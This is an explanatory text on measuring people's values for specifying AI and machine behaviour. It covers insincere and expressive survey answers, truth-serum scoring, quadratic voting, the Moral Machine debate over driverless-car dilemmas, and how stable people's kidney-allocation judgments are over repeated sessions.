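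Carson mainly advises making answers consequential. Respondents should believe that the government may act on the survey and that they would have to pay if it did. This raises p × B, but it also gives some people a strategic reason to misreport their views. The usual format is a yes-or-no vote on a policy at a stated price. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, call this format the field's "gold standard" but find many problems in 120 data sets that used it. In 22% of comparisons between two prices, support was higher at the higher price, which may be partly due to small samples. On average, 23% of people still said yes at or near the highest price. Some of them may have valued the policy that much, while others may have been voicing approval they didn't have to pay for.

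### Zeros that mean "no"

About a fifth of the people in the bird survey offered no money, and Desvousges and colleagues asked them why. They classed 95 of these answers as protests and excluded them. Some protesters said their household shouldn't have to pay, and others said the oil companies should. The researchers reasoned that these people might value the birds and object only to the way the survey proposed to pay for saving them.

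Excluding the 95 protest answers raised the mean modestly, from about $74 if they are counted as zeros to about $82 for the 855 answers that the researchers kept. The bigger problem is that Desvousges and colleagues used people's reasons to exclude offers of zero but not positive offers. A shopper who wrote $300 because he was angry with the oil companies probably stayed in the data, while one who wrote $0 for the same reason was dropped.

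The category was also broad enough to include people who said they couldn't work out a dollar amount, which sounds more like having no opinion than protesting. For value specification, "the oil companies should pay" is a useful answer because it expresses a principle about responsibility. The specifier should record it as a rejection of the question, along with the reason, because entering it as zero or deleting it would lose the principle.

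### Partisan answers about facts

It is hard to tell whether someone sincerely values a bird at $25. Sincerity is easier to study with questions of fact, because researchers can check the answers and pay people for correct ones.

*Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018), by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks, reports a survey run just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, when his press secretary was making false claims about the size of the crowd. Schaffner and Luks showed people two photographs of the National Mall, one from Trump's inauguration and one, with a visibly larger crowd, from Barack Obama's in 2009. They asked some respondents which photograph showed more people. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the one with the smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3% of people who hadn't voted. Respondents could see both photographs, so ignorance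 is an unlikely explanation. Schaffner and Luks concluded that some Trump voters knew the right answer and gave the wrong one to support him.

Other researchers have tried to discourage such answers by paying for correct ones. John Bullock and colleagues, in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), asked Democrats and Republicans questions that tend to divide the parties, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. In one experiment, small payments for correct answers narrowed the gap between the parties by about 60%. Adding a smaller payment for answering "don't know" brought the reduction to about 80%, so many of the partisan answers seem to have come from people who knew that they didn't know. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna, in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), found that paying for accuracy cut partisan differences in reports about the economy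 by about half.

These experiments may overstate how often people say things they don't believe. Ariel Malka and Mark Adelman argue in *Expressive Survey Responding* (2023) that payment can change an answer without exposing a hidden belief. Respondents who can win money may think harder or give the answer they expect the researchers to count as correct. In *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018), Adam Berinsky studied the rumours that Obama is a Muslim and that federal officials knew of the September 11 attacks in advance. He tried several ways of discouraging expressive answers, but hardly anyone abandoned the rumours.

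The two sets of results are compatible if expressive answers are common on some questions and rare on others. Few people have firm beliefs about past unemployment figures, so loyalty can easily determine their answers, whereas someone who repeats a rumour about Obama may have believed it for years. Berinsky's results suggest that people often mean their ugly or surprising answers, so it would be a mistake for a specifier to dismiss such answers as posturing.

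### Trolls and rare opinions

Some respondents give false answers for fun. In the 1990s, a large American study of adolescent health gave teenagers a questionnaire at school and later interviewed many of them at home. Xitao Fan and colleagues compared the two sets of answers in 2006. Of the 253 students who had claimed at school to have an artificial limb and were later interviewed at home, only two had one.

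Adults also give unserious answers, particularly in online surveys that anyone can join for a small reward. In 2022, the Pew Research Center asked members of one such panel whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve per cent of those under 30 said yes, although the true figure is practically zero. Some were probably joking, and others were probably clicking through to collect the reward.

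A few insincere answers barely change the measured support for a common opinion but can greatly inflate it for a rare one. Suppose 10 people in a survey of 1,000 sincerely believe that an AI assistant should never refuse an adult's request, and 30 trolls tick the same box. Measured support is then 4%, four times the true figure, and three in four apparent supporters are joking. If the specifier deletes everyone who gave this strange answer, the survey loses the 10 sincere answers along with the 30 insincere ones. Public consultations that moderate submissions run the same risk.

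It is safer to identify trolls by their answers to other questions. Joseph Robinson-Cimpian, in *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders* (2014), looked for students who claimed an improbable number of unrelated rare traits, such as being blind, being deaf and having several children. Suppose a check like this flags 27 of the 30 trolls in the example above and one of the 10 sincere supporters. Twelve supporters remain, nine of them sincere, and reported support is close to the true 1%. The check works badly if the rare traits correlate with the opinion. For example, deaf or blind users may have unusual views about an AI assistant because of their disability, and the check is more likely to flag them.

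In the same adolescent health study, more than 70% of the teenagers who had reported some attraction to their own sex said as young adults that they were exclusively heterosexual. Ritch Savin-Williams and Kara Joyner (2014) attributed this partly to jokers and partly to teenagers who misunderstood the question, and warned that such answers had distorted research on the health of gay teenagers. Gu Li and colleagues replied that these doubts were unjustified. Discarding the suspicious answers may exclude sincere gay teenagers, but keeping them may count pranksters as gay. Reporting the results with and without those answers would at least show how much the choice affects them.

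A shocking result can also come from the wording of the question. In the 1990s a Roper poll seemed to show that 22% of Americans thought the Holocaust had never happened. As Carson recounts, the question contained a confusing double negative, and when Roper reworded it the figure fell to 1%.

AI has made insincere answers cheaper and harder to detect. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero reported in 2025 that about a third of the participants they surveyed on one online platform had used AI to help write answers to open-ended questions. Sean Westwood built an AI respondent for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) that completed whole surveys while keeping up a consistent invented identity. It passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch inattentive people and bots. He calculated that 10 to 52 such responses, at about five cents each, would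 have been enough to change which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 election. Checks that look for contradictions are little use against a respondent like this, because its answers are consistent.

### Rewarding honesty when there is no right answer

Nobody can pay Ruth for a correct answer about whether privacy matters more than preventing harm. Dražen Prelec proposed a way around this in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Her score has two parts:

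score = ln(actual share giving her answer / average predicted share for that answer) + sum over all answers of [actual share × ln(her predicted share / actual share)]

The average is a geometric mean, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions, with a maximum of zero for a perfect prediction.

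Suppose the question is whether an AI assistant should report a user who is planning a serious crime. Everyone predicts that 20% will say yes, but 30% say yes.

- For people who said yes, the first part is ln(0.30 / 0.20), or about 0.41.
- For people who said no, it is ln(0.70 / 0.80), or about −0.13.
- For everyone, the second part is 0.30 × ln(0.20 / 0.30) + 0.70 × ln(0.80 / 0.70), or about −0.03.

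People who said yes therefore score about 0.38, and people who said no score about −0.16. The scheme depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who favours reporting tends to think that view is more common than other people realise, so she expects her honest answer to score well. Prelec proved that answering honestly gives the highest expected score if the sample is large, everyone else answers honestly, and people start from the same assumptions about how opinions are distributed.

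Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried this method on more than 2,000 academic psychologists in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices with Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012). They told some participants that the more honest their answers were, as measured by the method, the more would be donated to a charity of their choice. In that group, 1.7% admitted to having falsified data, compared with 0.6% of the others. People rarely confess to fraud as a joke, so the higher figure is probably nearer the truth, but nobody knows the true rate. Ray Weaver and Prelec (2013) could check honesty more directly, because they asked people which items on a list they recognised and included some that didn't exist. Scoring the answers with the same method reduced false claims of recognition.

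The method is weaker against jokes. To deter Ruth from typing "my dog", the reward must be worth more to her than the fun of typing it. A joke can also score well if it is more common than people predict. If they predict that 1% will type it and 5% do, the first part of the score is ln(5), or about 1.6, far more than either serious answer earned in the example.

Quadratic voting instead limits how many strong answers a person can give. Each person gets a budget of credits, and casting n votes on an issue takes n² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and ten take 100. With 100 credits, Ruth could cast ten votes for privacy and none for anything else, or five votes on each of four issues. On an ordinary rating scale, she could mark all four as extremely important without giving anything up. Each extra vote on an issue also takes more credits than the last. Her fifth vote on privacy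 uses 9 credits and her tenth uses 19, so she has reason to stop when another vote on privacy is worth less to her than the votes she could cast on other issues with the same credits.

In *Quadratic Voting in the Wild* (2017), David Quarfoot and colleagues found that people using rating scales often chose the extreme options, while those with a budget gave more graded answers. Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues (2021) found that votes on social causes matched how people divided real donations more closely than ratings did.

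A budget only restrains people who care about at least two of the issues. A troll who cares about none of them can spend all 100 credits on the silliest option and give up nothing he wants. The cost rule also assumes that each person has one account. Someone who casts ten votes from one account pays 100 credits, but would pay only 10 in total by casting one vote from each of ten accounts. AI respondents cost five cents apiece, which makes extra accounts very cheap.

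## The Moral Machine and its forced choices about driverless cars

The Moral Machine, a website that its designers call a "serious game", produced one of the largest collections of answers about how a machine should treat people. Since June 2016, it has asked visitors whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The players selected themselves, and a single click could hardly affect a real car, so they had as little to lose by joking as Ruth did.

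### What the players chose between

In each dilemma, the player clicks on whichever of two outcomes they prefer. In one, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. A session has 13 dilemmas.

The designers wanted to measure nine preferences at once: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, men or women, fit or less fit, high or low social status, legal crossers or jaywalkers, passengers or pedestrians, and staying on course or swerving. To separate these preferences, they used conjoint analysis, a method that works out the weight of each feature from choices between options that differ in several ways. The website varies the features at random, so on average the young and elderly groups are alike in everything but age. The researchers can then subtract how often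 players spare elderly groups from how often they spare young ones. The difference was 0.49, so players choosing between a young group and an elderly one spared the young about three times in four.

Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the elderly. They also tended to spare people crossing legally, people of higher status, the fit, women and pedestrians, with the preference weakening in that order. Their preference for keeping the car on course was the weakest of the nine.

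An average like 0.49 can come from very different populations. Everyone might spare the young three times in four, or three-quarters of players might always spare them and the rest never. The game was also poorly suited to measuring how consistently a player answered, because it drew on about 26 million possible dilemmas and a player would almost never see the same one twice.

Some results look like jokes, such as players being less willing to spare a criminal than a dog, though some players may have meant it. But the data can't be mostly noise, because answers varied between countries in ways that random clicking would not produce. Countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers closer to American ones, and players in countries with more economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing high-status characters. Many individual answers could still have been jokes, and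 these patterns don't show that players wanted real cars to act on their choices.

### Adding a third option

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the game never let players say that a feature such as gender should be ignored. They recruited about 3,000 people in samples meant to resemble the populations of the United States and Britain, and excluded 647 who failed attention checks. Of the remaining 2,352, about half chose between two policies, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

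The people with two options gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's players, and 87.7% of them chose to save women. Of the people with three options, 97.9% chose equal treatment. If the two groups were alike, at least 85% of people would save women if forced to choose but would prefer a car that ignored gender. These answers are consistent, because someone can have a view about how to break a tie without wanting anyone to break it that way. Equal treatment was the most common answer on every feature except the number of lives, where most people wanted the car to save more.

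"Treat equally" sounds pleasant partly because it doesn't mention killing, so Bigman and Gray ran a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Obeying the law was the exception, with 53.1% preferring to spare people who were crossing legally.

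In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only facts about the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the car that ignored personal features. But this was also a forced choice, so a respondent who wanted to protect children but hated ranking people by status had to accept the use of both age and status or reject both.

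Bigman and Gray also imagine a Moral Machine that makes players choose between black and white pedestrians. The players' combined answers might reveal a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want to share the road with cars that are programmed to act on it.

### The designers' reply

The designers responded in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They accepted that players could not ask for equal treatment directly, but said that players who wanted it could have chosen accordingly. Every dilemma involved at least two features, so someone who thought age shouldn't matter could have ignored it and decided on other grounds. If millions had done so, age would have been at the bottom of the list instead of near the top.

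They also argued that the new surveys had a framing effect of their own. The word "kill" appeared in the first two options of the original question but not in the third. One could describe the third option just as accurately, but much less attractively, as a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The second study's wording fell between these extremes, and on half of the questions it reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points.

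Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a page that players could open after their 13 dilemmas, with one slider for each of the nine preferences. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and a player who wanted equal treatment could put it in the middle. Results from 585,531 players confirmed the four strongest preferences, which were for humans, more lives, the young, and people crossing legally. For fitness, gender, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying on course, the most common position was equality, which fits the weak preferences found in the game.

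Social status was the exception, because players tended to spare people of high status in the dilemmas but most often asked for equal treatment on the sliders. The designers took this as a sign of a bias that players would not want a car to act on.

The sliders are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Each one started at a preference estimated from the choices the player had just made, so a player who left it alone appeared to confirm the game's result. The designers checked for this by looking only at sliders that players had moved, and the pattern was the same. But the starting position may still have influenced where players moved them. A slider in the middle could also mean either that the player thinks the car must treat both groups equally or that the player doesn't care.

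The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bigman and Gray's respondents and the slider users both mostly wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status, and to save more lives. They disagree about age and, to a lesser extent, jaywalking.

### What equal treatment would mean

A car that is about to hit either a child or an elderly person cannot follow an instruction to treat them equally. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, which only rules out certain reasons for a decision. The programmer still needs a rule for making it. The car could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between staying and swerving from one accident to the next.

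These rules have different results. Suppose a woman is in the car's path and swerving would kill a man. Staying on course ignores gender but gives the woman no chance of surviving, while choosing at random gives both an even chance. But if three people are in the car's path and one is beside it, choosing at random gives the three no better chance than the one. Now suppose a car is about to hit a mother and her child, and could save one by swerving left or the other by swerving right. If it always stayed on course, it would kill both. It would need a combined rule, such as choosing at random between the two options that save someone.

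Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people dilemmas about age, gender and status in which the third option was an impartial rule. People chose that option 76% of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose at random, and 61% when it was to alternate. Some of those who chose staying on course may have done so because they dislike swerving to kill someone, not because they want to be impartial. Most people still chose the impartial rule for gender (90%) and status (74%), but only a minority did for age. The two earlier surveys also covered the choice between young and old.

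| Third option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Treat the young and the elderly equally | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering age | 61.1% |
| Follow a stated rule (stay on course, choose at random or alternate) | 41.2% |

The samples differed, and the last one was small, so wording may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a specifier would report a large majority against favouring the young after asking only the first question, but a majority for it after asking only the last. The last question is closer to what a programmer has to decide, because it describes something a car can do.

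### A voting system in four steps

Some of the Moral Machine's designers also worked on a system that would turn the players' choices into decisions in four steps, which Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) describe in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*.

1. **Data collection.** People compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 voters, an average of 14 each.
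2. **Learning.** The system fits a model to each voter's choices. It describes every outcome by 23 features, such as the number of girls or whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and estimates how much weight the voter gives to each. An outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights.
3. **Summarisation.** The system averages the weights of all the voters to produce one model.
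4. **Aggregation.** In an emergency, the car uses the averaged weights to score the outcomes available to it and picks the highest.

The third step makes the system fast enough, since a car cannot run more than a million separate models in a split second. Noothigattu and colleagues intend the vote only as a last resort, when the car has no technical way left to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

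The model in the second step resembles Bradley–Terry but uses a slightly different curve. It assumes that an outcome's score shifts up or down at random each time a voter looks at it, and that the voter picks whichever outcome then scores higher. If one outcome normally scores 2 and the other 1, the model predicts that the voter will choose the first about 84% of the time.

Fourteen answers are far too few to determine 23 weights reliably for one person. The researchers tested this step on simulated voters with only ten features each. The learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100. Averaging over a million people should cancel many individual errors, but it won't remove an error that most models share.

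### Why the voting rule stops mattering

Different voting rules often produce different winners. Plurality picks the option that most people rank first, while the Borda count gives points based on every position in a ranking, so a widely liked second choice can win. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that such rules pick the same option in their model, so they did not have to choose between them.

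The proof depends on a relation called swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that puts A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. Suppose a car can stay on course (A), swerve left (B) or swerve right (C), and 100 people rank the three.

| Ranking with A above B | People | Same ranking with A and B exchanged | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | B, A, C | 15 |
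| A, C, B | 20 | B, C, A | 10 |
| C, A, B | 15 | C, B, A | 10 |

In each row the left-hand ranking is more common, so A swap-dominates B. A also swap-dominates C by the same comparison. It is hard to see how a sensible voting rule could pick B or C over A.

Theorem 3.1 in the paper makes this exact. It applies when rankings come from scores with the kind of random shifts described above, or from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings. In either case, the option with the highest typical score wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that meets three conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and never make a winner lose, or a loser win, because some people ranked the winner higher. Plurality, the Borda count and many other common rules meet these conditions.

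The theorem holds because the model gives each option a single typical score and the same amount of random variation. If A's score is higher than B's, any ranking with A above B is at least as likely as the same ranking with A and B swapped, so A swap-dominates B. Scores can always be put in order, so the option with the highest score swap-dominates all the rest.

Real voters may not fit this pattern. In the three neighbours' Condorcet cycle, no priority swap-dominates another. If each neighbour gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second and 1 to their third, every priority averages 2, and the cycle becomes a tie. The system's model therefore always produces a transitive group ranking, whatever the voters think. It also assumes that each voter has consistent scores underneath the random variation. The data could hardly test that assumption, because players almost never compared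 the same three outcomes in all three pairs.

Noothigattu and colleagues checked the averaged model on 3,000 test cases. Its choices matched a Borda count of the individual voters' models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This is good evidence that averaging loses little information from the individual models, but it can't show that those models describe the voters correctly. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't test this on the Moral Machine data.

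### How averaging can override a minority

A system can match an overall vote closely and still rarely produce the outcome a minority prefers. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied the averaging step with a simplified population of two groups, each with a single set of weights, and asked how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree.

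Even if everyone answers honestly, a minority wins less often than its size would suggest. Suppose the minority is 30% of the population. If the groups disagree about half of all dilemmas, averaging everyone's weights implies that the minority wins about 26% of the disputed ones. If they disagree about five dilemmas in six, it wins only about one in eight of those. The more the groups disagree, the more their weights cancel out in the average, and what remains mostly reflects the larger group's weights. If the minority's weights are the exact opposite of the majority's, the minority never wins.

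People can also exaggerate their preferences to shift the average. If the minority overstates how much it cares about pedestrians, the majority can overstate its concern for passengers until the average matches what the majority really wants. Feffer and colleagues proved that at any stable point, where neither group gains by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed, there may be no stable point.

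The Moral Machine's players probably didn't answer this way, since doing so requires knowing how large each group is and where the average lies. If a government announced that it would program cars from the results, people would have a reason to find out.

Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean removes an individual's incentive to exaggerate. But in the two-group case the median is always the majority's own weight, so the minority does even worse. Drawing one person at random and using their weights gives everyone a reason to answer honestly, and gives a 30% minority a 30% chance of setting the rules. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance. It would also be risky with answers from a website like the Moral Machine, because the person drawn might have been joking.

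### Whether public preferences settle the question

In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the philosopher John Harris objects to the whole approach. He describes its argument as a chain of three links. The first finds out what the public prefers and claims popular acceptance for cars programmed to match, the second treats public agreement as a moral licence, and the third treats that licence as permission to program cars to decide who dies. Harris thinks every link fails. His objection to the third is the most damaging for value specification because better survey methods cannot answer it, since even a perfectly measured preference for killing the elderly would still be only a preference.

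In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, an essay for Behavioral Scientist, the Moral Machine's designers reject the idea that "what is popular is always right" and say that nobody should translate the game's results directly into policy. They want experts to know what the public thinks so that the experts can prepare for a backlash when they overrule it. For example, the German government's expert commission on driverless cars prohibited any distinction by age, while the game's players strongly favoured sparing children.

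This answer works better for the survey than for the voting system, where the public's averaged weights determine who dies when the law doesn't settle the case. A rule like the German one would limit the damage if lawmakers had anticipated the relevant feature.

Experts can be inconsistent too. The German commission recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries, but also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. The Moral Machine's designers suggest using public preferences as a tiebreaker in such cases. That is reasonable when the choice is about how many lives to save, since people wanted to save more lives in the game, the sliders and Bigman and Gray's survey. The tiebreaker would be much less reliable for age, because the majority preference changes depending on how the question is asked.

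## Kidney allocation questions asked again days later

Researchers who study kidney allocation have measured how often people change their answers, which the Moral Machine could not show. They asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, then asked again a few days later.

### Priorities from a seven-minute survey

Many people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate one but isn't a medical match. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant. Sometimes several sets tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, proposed using ordinary people's moral judgments to break the ties.

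They first asked 100 people which characteristics of a patient should count, and kept the three most popular: age, habits that affect health, and general health. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs in one sitting, which took seven minutes on average. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank was chosen in 94% of comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission was chosen in 6%.

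Freedman and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the answers and used the scores in a simulated exchange, only to break ties between solutions. The algorithm matched about 62% of patients with or without the scores. With them, it matched the top-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the bottom-scoring ones. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order produced almost the same matches, so the size of the scores hardly mattered.

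The researchers presented this as a proof of concept and wanted doctors, patients and donors to take part in any real scheme. They acknowledged that people's moral judgments are inconsistent, but each person saw each pair only once, so the survey could not measure that inconsistency.

Because only the order matters, some inconsistency doesn't change the result. Suppose 60 of 100 people usually favour patient A over patient B, and everyone switches from their usual answer 14% of the time. On a given day, about 57 people will choose A (86% of the 60 plus 14% of the 40), so A still wins. But if A's supporters find the choice hard and switch 25% of the time, while B's supporters switch only 5% of the time, A gets about 47 votes and loses. A specifier therefore needs to know how often people change their answers and whether one side does so more than the other.

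### Ten sessions in two weeks

In an earlier study, *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in six dilemmas like the trolley problem, and asked again about a week later. On average, 14% of the ratings moved from one side of the scale to the other. A related project, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), found that people's reasons could not easily explain such changes.

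In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people kidney allocation questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They recruited 30 and 82 people for two small studies and analysed the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the 600 questions. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that were repeated in every session with the patients and their characteristics in a different order. The researchers expected three of the six to be easy and three to divide people.

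In the second study, people gave their usual answer to the easy pairs more than 99% of the time. On the divisive pairs, they gave a different answer 12–14% of the time. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues report a rate of around 10–18% for controversial cases. In one divisive pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent and has waited five years for a kidney. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three years. Participants chose A 53% of the time. The sample was too small and the split too even to show which patient most people would favour.

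Carelessness does not explain the changes well. Participants in the second study were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual one. For the pair above, those answers took about 14 seconds on average, compared with 9 for the usual answer. Participants' answers changed most when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

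Someone indifferent between two patients may pick A one day and B the next without her priorities changing. But the choice matters to the patients, as Boerstler and colleagues point out. They think that a single survey is enough when the answer is clear or little depends on it, but that policies on matters as serious as kidney allocation should not rest on surveys that never test whether answers change.

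### Five sessions and harder cases

In a later, larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. They analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and only 132 people completed all five. Those who stayed may have been more careful than those who left, so the true rate of changed answers could be higher.

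Each patient had eight characteristics, and each session again had 60 pairs. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest, seven characteristics favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the next two, two characteristics favoured each patient and the other four were equal. In the last two, four characteristics favoured each patient. The table shows one of the easiest pairs and one of the last two.

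| Characteristic | Easy pair: A | Easy pair: B | Hard pair: A | Hard pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly work hours after transplant | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Drinks a day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Serious past crimes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | morbidly obese | normal | normal | underweight |
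| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 10% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so less often on the two easiest pairs. The researchers measured this with response stability, the share of times a person gives their most common answer. Someone who sees a pair ten times and chooses A eight times has a response stability of 80%. The measure cannot fall below 50%, and a person who answered by flipping a coin ten times would score about 62% on average, because one side usually comes up more than five times. A 20% rate of departure is therefore about halfway between perfect consistency and guessing.

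Model stability measures whether a person seems to use the same priorities from one session to the next. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each session's answers, then had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices for the same 10,000 random pairs:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Model stability tended to be lower when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak.

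With only sixty answers to fit, two models of the same person can differ even if the person hasn't changed. Boerstler and colleagues checked for this by simulating respondents who followed a fixed rule. In their second study, models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated respondent agreed on 89% of pairs, compared with 80% for real people. Models of two different people agreed on 73%, only slightly less than models of the same person.

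Keswani and colleagues divided the 404 participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers | Model | People | How they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few characteristics and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more characteristics, then narrowed in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many characteristics throughout and gave them similar weights each time |
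| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most characteristics and kept changing their weights |

Dividing at the median means that about half the participants count as unstable on each measure, however stable the whole sample is. But the groups do differ in how predictable their choices are. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. With a single model trained on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was only 5 points, but that model made more mistakes in every group, so the smaller difference doesn't mean that pooling solved the problem.

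### What asking three times can fix

Suppose Ruth gives her usual answer to a question 85% of the time and departs from it at random. A model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 85% of the time, and no model can do better, because her departures can't be predicted. Some of the extra error for people whose answers change is therefore unavoidable, and doesn't show that the model is wrong about their priorities.

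Asking her three times and taking the majority recovers her usual answer more reliably. The chance that she gives it at least twice is:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

The first term is the chance that Ruth gives that answer all three times, and the second is the chance that she gives it exactly twice. The calculation requires the three answers to be independent. If she answers all three times on one tired evening, she may make the same mistake each time.

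The method fails if Ruth is changing her mind. Suppose she answers ten times. She chooses A the first six times, then switches to B for the last four because she has come to think that dependents matter more than waiting time. The majority answer is A, the view she has abandoned. Her response stability is 60%, about what she would get by flipping a coin. A program given the point at which she changed her mind could predict all ten answers, so the limit on accuracy no longer applies.

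### Which answer should count

Each way of choosing among Ruth's answers assumes a different reason for the change.

- The first answer should count if she was attentive at the start and later grew tired.
- The latest should count if she has learned more about what she values.
- An average or majority makes sense if she has a steady view and sometimes slips.
- None should count if she has no view yet. If she is indifferent, the specifier should record a tie.

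Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare a person who changes her answer for no reason to two equally competent people who disagree. The two answers cannot both be correct, and nothing shows which one to trust.

Choices alone often don't show why a person's answers changed. The 196 people with stable answers tended to use fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have tired of reading eight rows of information, or worked out which characteristic mattered most to them. Either would produce the same clicks, but the early answers are a better guide to their priorities if they got tired, and the later ones are better if they worked out what mattered. The same problem arises when people rate the same chatbot reply twice and give different ratings.

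Keswani and colleagues also asked those who finished all five sessions how much each characteristic had influenced them. People with stable answers gave ratings that matched their choices less closely than others' ratings did, probably because they called many characteristics important but used only a few. They may have been taking shortcuts, though people may also list whatever they think ought to matter. A specifier could learn more by asking for reasons at the time of each choice. She could also repeat the questions after a long break, when people should drop any shortcuts they took because they were tired but keep their considered views.

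### How people explain their choices

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans as they considered three pairs of patients. Two of the pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' divisive cases, and these pairs also split the interviewees, 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

Half of the interviewees counted some characteristics only past a threshold, or otherwise didn't give every unit equal weight. One ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it was small, and treated having one dependent the same as having two. Another looked first at years of life gained and considered dependents only if the years were close. Tversky thought this kind of rule produced circular choices. Commonly used models give each characteristic a fixed weight and add up the results, so they would represent these people badly even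 if their answers never changed.

Four interviewees changed their minds about whether a characteristic was relevant. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then began using them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Six were unsure of some judgments, and several wanted more information about the patients. Missing information can make answers unstable, because someone who imagines a patient's children as young on Monday and as teenagers on Thursday may choose differently. Stating the children's ages can prevent this. The interviews covered only three pairs each, so they cannot show how common any of these causes is or whether the reconsidered answers were better.

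All these respondents judged imaginary patients, and most had no personal stake in the result. Transplant doctors or patients might give steadier answers, or they might find the choices harder because they know more about the consequences. Lay people's answers are still relevant because, as Freedman and colleagues observe, medical training does not obviously help anyone decide how much a patient's dependents should count.

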